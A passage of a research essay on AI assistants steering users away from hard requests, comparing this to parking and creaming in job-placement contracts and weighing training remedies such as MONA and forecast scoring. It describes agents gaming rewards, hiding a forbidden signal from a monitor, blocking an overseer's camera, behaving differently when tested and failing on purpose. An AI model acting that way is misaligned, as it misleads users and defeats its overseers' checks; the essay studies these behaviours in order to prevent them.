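Replaying a past conversation with a new model shows what that model would write next, but not whether the user would then give up, because the user's recorded answer was to the old reply. Recent conversations also leave out people who have stopped bringing hard requests, just as a programme's records leave out people who never applied.

### Do simulated users give in as people do?

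The training experiment depends on simulated users, who differ from people in ways that could make steering look easier or harder than it is. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Some simulated users also changed course more often than people did. GPT-4o did so in 19.1% of its turns and people in 8.4%, although the researchers detected these changes only by matching word patterns.

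Phan and colleagues used the same human figure as Zhou and colleagues and reported a larger gap from it, but they tested a newer assistant than Zhou and colleagues' GPT-5.2. If they reused the earlier human results, the better assistant would explain part of the difference. Models trained to play users came within 10.3 points of the human figure, while every general-purpose model missed it by at least 14.9.

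Simulated users seem less likely than real ones to walk away, which matters for any test of discouragement. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made its messages less eager on average, but it then underestimated the interest of people who went on to buy.

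Real users also respond to disagreement differently from simulated ones. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulated user, played by GPT-6 Luna, pushed back at the same rate after both, 27.1%. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, disputing 48.8% of challenges that another model judged incorrect and 21.1% of those judged correct. Real users disputed 23.8% and 19.3%, respectively.

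If claims about difficulty work the same way, Luna would be harder to mislead than a person, and an assistant trained with Luna would get less reward for exaggerating than it would with people. Two Claude models and another GPT model distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but pushed back more often overall.

The proposed experiment uses a random draw to avoid relying on a language model's decision to give in. Researchers still wouldn't know how often people would give in, so they should run the experiment at several levels of persuadability and find out which is closest to human behaviour.

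Even with a fixed goal, a simulated user can change in other ways. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found that simulated users with identical descriptions can act like different people depending on what they hear. A simulated user who hears that a repair is very difficult might start to act like a beginner who never needed the repair much. Different versions of an assistant would then be talking to different kinds of user.

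Lin and colleagues check whether the groups of simulated users are comparable by asking them about traits that the assistant couldn't have changed. If 30% of users claimed to be professional programmers after talking to one copy of the assistant and 45% after talking to another, the two groups would no longer be comparable. Adding relevant traits to the users' descriptions often reduced the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

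Simulated users can also forget part of their goal, which might look as if the assistant talked them out of it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user to do both, and it succeeded in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. Some test conversations with immovable users would reveal such lapses, because these users should never drop any part of their goal.

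*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. That may be true for ranking assistants but not for predicting whether a user gives up. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends comparing whole sets of real and simulated conversations in the same scenarios, because each simulated conversation can look realistic even when the overall pattern is wrong.

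A smaller study with people would therefore have to confirm the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested simulator-trained assistants with 283 participants. They preferred an assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons, which is about chance. An assistant trained with a simulator based on real users' messages won 58%. If people didn't respond to steering learned in simulation, the reason might be that the simulated users were unrealistic. Participants should also bring their own tasks because, as Chen points out, someone paid to pursue an assigned goal never really decides to abandon it.

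### Could the assistant recognise the test?

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

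Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests.

In the proposed experiment, all the copies would face the same test, so recognizing it needn't by itself create a difference between them. But the training conversations would also be simulated, so a copy might learn to redirect only users who sound simulated. The experiment would then overstate how much the copy steers real people. A copy might also avoid discouraging users when it suspects a test, which would hide the effect.

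One check is to remove conversations in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, then repeat the analysis. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this while studying a different question. It removed 2.7% of one set of transcripts and 0.9% of another, and the main comparison barely changed. This check can miss a lot, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of every model it studied distinguished tests from real use. Replaying real conversations would be a useful second check because it gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

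### Refusals, honest advice and tedious work

An assistant might turn down a hard request because it seems dangerous. Researchers can make this less likely by using harmless requests and matching the hard and easy ones by subject. They should also record the reason for each refusal, because a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a separate answer for requests that company policy ruled out. People judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, so people should also review a sample of the check's decisions.

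The researchers could separate steering from honest advice by varying how much the user values the hard version of the task. At the success rates in the worked example, switching to the easy version leaves the user worse off if the hard version is worth five times as much, but better off if it is worth only twice as much. The assistant could find out which case applies by asking the user.

The revised-request grader gives the assistant the same reward whether the user gains or loses by switching. If training taught the assistant to give better advice, the assistant would redirect more of the users who gain from switching. If it also redirected more of the users who lose, that would be evidence of steering.

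A hard request may also be long or tedious, and the more capable models in an earlier experiment tended to avoid long, tedious lists even when each item was easy. The test should include long requests that the assistant nearly always completes, such as converting 160 temperatures, and short ones that it often fails, such as finding a one-line bug in an unfamiliar program. If the drop rate rises with length among requests with the same success rate, the assistant is avoiding tedium. If the drop rate rises as the success rate falls among requests of the same length, difficulty is the better explanation.

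## What keeps steering from paying?

An agent gains nothing by steering when easier work brings it no extra reward. A principal can count every case it assigned when scoring the agent, give more reward for hard cases, or give no credit for changing what the user wants. It can also reward accurate forecasts of success, which makes it riskier for the agent to discourage users from hard tasks. Governments have long counted every case and paid more for hard ones in their contracts, with mixed results. Some AI developers already count every assigned case, and researchers have tested in small experiments whether to withhold credit for changing what users want. Strict versions of these remedies can push an agent to keep working on tasks it should hand back.

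### Counting every assigned case

Under a contract, a principal can forbid a provider to return clients and judge it on its results for everyone referred. The British Work Programme came close to this. It assigned claimants to its main contractors at random, and its official measure of success divided job outcomes by all referrals. Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, calculate that just under 15% of referrals led to a job outcome in the first 27 months.

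Contractors could still save money by neglecting, or "parking", their hard cases. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reports that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help participant than they had intended when they bid. One provider told Rees and colleagues that some customers might never find work within the two years, so the firm would never earn anything from them, and admitted to "a level of parking". If a contract stops providers from turning people away but pays only for successes, a provider has a reason to park the people it would have rejected.

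The government tried to prevent parking with minimum service standards. It let the contractors write their own, which produced 212 standards that it couldn't monitor effectively. The National Audit Office found that even after new monitoring began in 2013, officials had limited ability to spot parking. It recommended checking the standards separately for each type of claimant, since an average can look acceptable even when one group gets almost no help. A developer could likewise require a minimum number of searches or test runs on every task, but an agent could meet the minimum with pointless ones.

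The measure must also follow the same people over time. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 people one year and 600 the next, and 30% of each group find jobs a year later. In the second year the contractor records 300 jobs against 600 new referrals, an apparent success rate of 50%. The Work Programme's bonuses depended on a measure similarly sensitive to changes in referrals. The National Audit Office expected all 40 contracts to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, at a cost of £31 million, when an accurate measure would have justified only £6 million. A company could make the same mistake if it divided the tasks its agents finished this week by the tasks they started this week.

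AI developers can discourage steering during training by grading the agent on the original request and counting a dropped or changed request as a failure. The best evidence that this can work comes from the coding assistant Composer, which stopped issuing broken commands once its developers counted them as failures. *LOGIGEN* and the system built by Zhao and colleagues grade assistants on the customer's original goal. Both produced assistants that completed more tasks, though neither study set out to measure steering.

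Grading the original request doesn't by itself prevent parking. If each task has its own attempt and effort isn't penalised, the assistant gains nothing by holding back. But some training methods deduct reward for long answers. Suppose success earns 1, and the deduction is 0.35 for a full attempt at a hard request and 0.01 for a cursory one. With a 30% chance of success, the full attempt earns 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 on average. The cursory attempt earns −0.01 even if it never succeeds, so training would favour parking. To prevent this, the deduction for a full attempt has to stay well below the attempt's expected reward.

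The rule also discourages some good advice, because the assistant gets no reward for suggesting an easier task even when switching would benefit the user. Developers can list acceptable alternatives for a simulated user, but a real user's original request may be unclear, and an assistant's leading questions could shape the goal before anyone records it.

### Paying more for harder cases

Difficulty adjustment lets a principal reward results without rewarding easy cases. The American job-training programme did this by lowering the standard for agencies that enrolled people who were less likely to find work:

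adjusted standard = baseline − sum of (weight for each characteristic × share of trainees who have it).

In 1992–93 the baseline employment rate was 86%, and the weight for high school dropouts was 18.4 percentage points. If dropouts made up 30% of an agency's trainees, its standard fell by about 5.5 points. With all the characteristics included, agencies' standards in 1993 ranged from 37% to 74%.

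*Curbing cream-skimming* (Courty, Kim and Marschke, 2008) tested whether agencies responded to three changes in these weights. The government calculated the weights from past results nationwide, so a single agency had almost no influence over them. The study divided about 680,000 trainees into narrow groups, such as black women without a high school diploma, and compared changes in each group's weight with changes in its share of an agency's trainees.

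Agencies took more people from the groups whose weights rose. When a group's employment weight rose by one standard deviation, about 13 points, its share of trainees rose by about 0.1 percentage points. That is small for one group, but the average agency had 291 groups. Courty and colleagues estimate that raising the weight for women by one standard deviation would increase women's share of places by 14.7 percentage points.

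The real changes were much smaller. The weight for women varied only between 5.0 and 7.2 points, which by the same arithmetic would shift their share by about 2.4 points. Even that estimate may be too high. The weight for dropouts fell by almost 12 points between 1993 and 1998, but their share of the people leaving the programme fell only from 21.1% to 20.5%. Other weights changed at the same time, so this comparison isn't a proper test. The study also found no effect from the weights for earnings, and no clear effect from either set of weights among people who weren't on welfare.

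Agencies still selected among applicants within each group. When a group's weight rose by one standard deviation, the employment rate among its trainees fell by about 2 percentage points. This suggests that agencies had been taking the most promising people in each group and had to accept less promising ones to enrol more. Courty and colleagues consider this a minor problem because employment rates differed far more between groups, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. But the groups that had any trainees averaged only about four people per agency each year, so chance alone would produce much of that spread.

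#### Higher prices in the Work Programme

The Work Programme put claimants into nine groups, mostly by the benefit they received, and paid contractors more for the groups it expected to be harder to place. The most a contractor could earn ranged from £3,810 for young jobseekers to £13,720 for some people who had recently received a benefit for illness or disability.

Creaming and parking seem to have persisted. Rees and colleagues found that disabled participants had markedly lower job outcome rates than other participants in every one of the 40 contracts. They accept that these figures don't prove parking, since disabled people face extra barriers to work whatever a contractor does. But several providers described the practice in interviews. Margaret Hodge, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, concluded in its *Work programme* (2014) that the higher payments had not stopped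 contractors from parking harder-to-help people.

One reason is that each payment group mixed easy and hard cases. A provider described a client who carried a mirror to ward off evil spirits and whose benefit put him in a low-paying group. Carter and Whitworth matched 528 people from a national household survey to four of the payment groups and found that nearly all the variation in their predicted chances of finding lasting work was within the groups. A statistical model using personal characteristics was much better at separating easy cases from hard ones. About 37% of the tenth it rated most likely to find lasting work did so, compared with less than 2% of the tenth it rated least likely. Carter and Whitworth seem to have fitted and checked the model on the same small sample, so it would probably be less accurate for new people.

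Carter and Whitworth propose using such a model to set three new price bands, as Australia has done with four. They also describe a method that doesn't require rating individuals, in which the payment for each success rises as the provider succeeds with more of its caseload. A provider that helps only its easiest clients never reaches the higher rates. This method assumes that the easiest clients find work first, and a provider still has no reason to help people whose chances are too low to make helping them worthwhile even at the top rate.

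The higher prices may also have been too low to cover the cost of helping the hardest cases. Contractors told the National Audit Office that funding for these groups was lower than they had expected. A decade later, Doyle, Nightingale and colleagues (2024), in *Effective contracting of employment and health services*, still listed creaming and parking among the main drawbacks of paying by results. They recommend defences including differentiated payments and more detailed contracts, but warn that these measures leave providers less room to innovate.

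#### Difficulty-adjusted rewards in training

A developer could copy these price bands by rewarding a hard success three times as much as an easy one. In the worked example, an honest attempt and a redirection would then earn the same average reward. But a band labelled "hard" might contain tasks with chances of success from 10% to 50%. With a reward of 3 per success, honest attempts at these tasks would earn between 0.3 and 1.5 on average, while redirecting to the easy version would earn 0.9. The assistant would attempt tasks with a chance above 30% and steer users away from the rest, much as contractors could within a payment group.

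Group-relative training creates another problem because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so multiplying every reward for one prompt by the same number doesn't change the advantages. Raising the reward for a hard prompt therefore has no effect unless successes on the original request earn more than successes on the easier version. Even that may not be enough, as these advantages for a group of eight conversations show.

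| Successes in the group | Redirected success | Honest success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each, both paid 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One of each, redirected paid 1/3 and honest paid 1 | +0.50 | +2.50 | −0.50 |
| One redirected success only, paid 1/3 | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| One redirected success only, paid 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Reducing the reward for an easier task works well when at least one honest attempt succeeds. When none does, the redirected conversation gets the same advantage as it would with the full reward. This is most likely on the hardest tasks, where the incentive to steer is strongest. Without the division that normalizes the advantage, it would fall to about 0.29, which is still positive. The incentive disappears completely only when the easier task earns no reward, meaning that the grader scores the original request.

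#### Who decides what counts as hard?

Adjusting rewards for difficulty gives the agent a reason to make its cases look hard. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American public health insurance programme for older people, the government pays plans more for members with more serious diagnoses, which the plans themselves report. In *Upcoding* (2020), the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton compared changes in average recorded illness across counties as private plans gained or lost members. They estimate that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been real conditions that traditional Medicare didn't record, but the plans received more money for the same patients either way.

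An assistant could do something similar if a language model rated a task's difficulty after reading the conversation. Presenting an easy task as hard would earn it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 instead of 0.9, so developers should set the rating before the conversation starts, for example from the success rate of an older model whose training has ended.

Using the assistant's recent success rate to set rewards would be less safe, because failing now would raise the reward for succeeding later. Heckman and colleagues describe a similar weakness in American job training. Officials wanted continuous improvement, which probably gave agencies a reason to perform worse early on so they could improve later. A developer could reveal the same incentive to an assistant by choosing between versions based on their adjusted scores over several months.

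### Withholding credit for changing the user

A principal can also reduce or remove the incentive to steer. In contracts, this usually means tying less of the fee to results, as the Dutch benefit administration did when it paid half the fee regardless of results. Doyle and colleagues found programmes that linked from 30% to over 90% of payments to outcomes. The British government temporarily went further during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it reimbursed providers' costs and added a set profit. Such contracts give providers less reason to select easier cases, but also less reason to get people into work.

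A developer can train more selectively by keeping the reward for completing a task but withholding the part that the assistant earned by changing the user's request. Researchers have proposed two ways to do this.

#### Path-specific objectives

An action can raise an agent's reward through several chains of cause and effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes objectives that count only some of these chains. The designer first identifies a "delicate" part of the world, which is hard to specify a good reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then gets the reward it would have received if that part had developed as it would under some default action.

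In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing them earns nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can still use the short route.

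For an assistant, the delicate part would be the user's request. The simplest version assumes that the request never changes, so it grades the assistant on the original request. A more flexible version assumes that the user had talked to a neutral assistant. If 20% of users would have chosen the easier task after hearing only the true odds, the assistant can earn credit for that 20% but not for any others it persuades. This preserves honest advice, but the developer has to predict what users would have done. The developer can rerun the conversation with a neutral reply if the user is simulated, but can't observe both conversations with a real user.

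Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in the simulated news service described earlier, treating users' interests as delicate. Three versions of the objective slowed the change in those interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. None stopped the change, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Context swapping seemed to work better at first but led to more change by the end.

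The result is relevant to substitution, which changes what a user asks for, but not to case selection. The researchers deliberately left recommenders free to influence which users came back, and the mix of returning users changed about as fast as before. To prevent both, a developer would have to protect the mix of users as well as their wishes. The simulation also shows that an assistant with no reason to steer users may still do so as a side effect. If it sounds worried about every hard task, some users will give up, even though training never rewarded this.

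#### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, doesn't need a model of what the user would otherwise have wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for everything that follows. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be:

ordinary credit for step 1 = reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

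MONA credit for step 1 = reward 1 + the overseer's approval of step 1.

The overseer can consider the long-term effects of an agent's step but must judge the step without seeing how it turned out. A reply that talks a user into an easy task would therefore get no credit when the assistant later completes that task.

The earlier coding experiment, in which an agent learned to set itself easy tests, was one of three by Farquhar and colleagues. In another, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to accept them. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described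 the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. When trained with MONA, it ignored nationality and scored about as well as it could without that information.

The third experiment used a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. If it blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original experiment's published data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

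That version used approval based on perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with approval from models trained to predict whether a move would lead to intended play or cheating. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to do the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have helped. The result shows that a low rate of cheating isn't enough, since an agent that can't do the task may also be unable to cheat.

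MONA reduces performance somewhat by design. An agent that gets no credit for later success can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They also found that when approval was very noisy, the agent needed credit from further ahead to do its task well, which made cheating more likely if the horizon grew too long. MONA agents earned less measured reward in both the loan and coding experiments. In 2025 the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

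An obvious way to automate approval would undo the benefit. In the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used its score as approval for the first step. The agent again learned to hide hints of nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy picked them up. Likewise, a developer might judge an assistant's reply by having a simulated user and a frozen assistant finish the conversation. If replies that lead to easier tasks end in more successes, they would get more approval, and the incentive to steer would return.

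MONA also doesn't stop an assistant from misleading the overseer in a single reply. In the worked example, attempting the hard task is worth 1.5 to the user on average and a redirection is worth 0.9, so a well-informed overseer would approve the attempt. If the assistant convinces the overseer that the chance of success is 10% when it is actually 30%, the attempt appears to be worth 0.5 and the overseer approves the redirection. To prevent this, the overseer needs an estimate of difficulty that the assistant has no reason to distort.

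### Rewarding honest forecasts

People bidding for contracts also have reasons to distort their forecasts, though usually upward. Bidders for the Work Programme originally expected 42% of easier-to-help claimants to reach a job outcome. The National Audit Office found that 32% of the most recent group to finish had done so. A weak economy may explain part of the gap, but promising more also helps firms win work.

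A squared-error score rewards an agent for giving its true estimate. The agent states a chance of success q, and the outcome counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its penalty is the square of the difference. Suppose the true chance is 40%. If the assistant says 10%, its average penalty is

0.4 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.324 + 0.006 = 0.33.

If an agent has a 40% chance of success and forecasts 40%, its average penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is smallest when the agent reports the true chance.

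The score works only if someone attempts the task. An assistant that forecasts a 10% chance of success and persuades the user to give up never faces a penalty, so the developer has to make sure that some discouraged tasks are attempted anyway. It should choose these tasks at random, because the ones users insist on may be unusual. The assistant must not know whether a task has been chosen when it makes its forecast. In training, these attempts take only computing time. With real users, a company could sometimes run them in the background on a copy of the user's files.

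A lottery that selects few requests does little to deter steering if steering greatly increases the reward. Suppose the grader scores the revised request, and saying 10% instead of the true 40% persuades an extra 30% of users to accept an easy task with a 90% chance of success. If the lottery selects a tenth of requests, lying raises the expected score by 0.9 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.135 per conversation but adds only 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 to the average penalty. The developer would have to make the forecast penalty 15 times as large to cancel the gain.

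A penalty that large would give the assistant a reason to fail on purpose. After an honest forecast of 40%, the penalty is 0.36 if the assistant succeeds and 0.16 if it fails. Multiplied by 15, the difference is 3, which outweighs a reward of 1 for success. The developer could prevent this by having a frozen copy make the attempt, or by applying the forecast penalty only to the words of the forecast.

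Combining forecast scoring with grading of the original request would be simpler. The assistant then gains nothing by lying in the forecast, so even a small penalty favours honesty, and with a multiplier below 1 failing is never worthwhile. An assistant could still give an honest number and surround it with alarming language. A developer could check for this by asking another model to infer a percentage from the wording alone and comparing it with the stated forecast.

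### Leaving room to hand work back

If every handoff counts as a failure, a stuck agent has nothing to lose by continuing, even if that means guessing passwords or running up a large bill. Chen and colleagues found this over-persistence in many coding agents, and it became much less common when the agents had a tool and instructions for asking for help.

Contractors can hold on to cases for too long as well. A subcontractor in the Work Programme told Rees and colleagues that a main contractor's advisers weren't referring people with addictions or mental health problems to it, even though the advisers couldn't find those people jobs themselves. The subcontractor sent staff to work beside the advisers and remind them to refer people. Rees and colleagues suggest that some parking came from this kind of inexperience rather than from financial calculation.

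A fixed reward for handing work back would correct over-persistence but encourage case selection. If every handoff received a reward of 0.35, an agent would gain by returning any task it had less than a 35% chance of completing, including the hard requests in the worked example. The reward should therefore depend on whether the handoff was justified. In training, developers can plant obstacles they know an agent can't overcome, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests. For other tasks, a second agent could attempt a random sample of those handed back, although its failure wouldn't prove that a task was impossible.

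Even a reward for justified handoffs can favour easy work. Suppose completing a task earns 1, and handing it back earns 0.5 if the obstacle is real and nothing if it isn't. If the agent continues, it can complete the task only if the obstacle isn't real, and then with probability s. It earns more on average by handing the task back when it thinks the probability of a real obstacle is above s / (s + 0.5). This threshold is 64% for an easy task with s = 0.9 and 38% for a hard one with s = 0.3, so the agent would give up on hard tasks with weaker evidence.

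Penalising unjustified handoffs narrows the gap. With a penalty of 1, the thresholds become 79% for easy tasks and 72% for hard ones. But the agent will then keep working on a hard task even when it thinks it has a 70% chance of failing without help. Whether that is acceptable depends on what continuing could damage. Spending a few more minutes on a failing test may do little harm, but repeatedly trying to get around a locked folder could do real harm, so the handoff penalty should be smaller in the second case.
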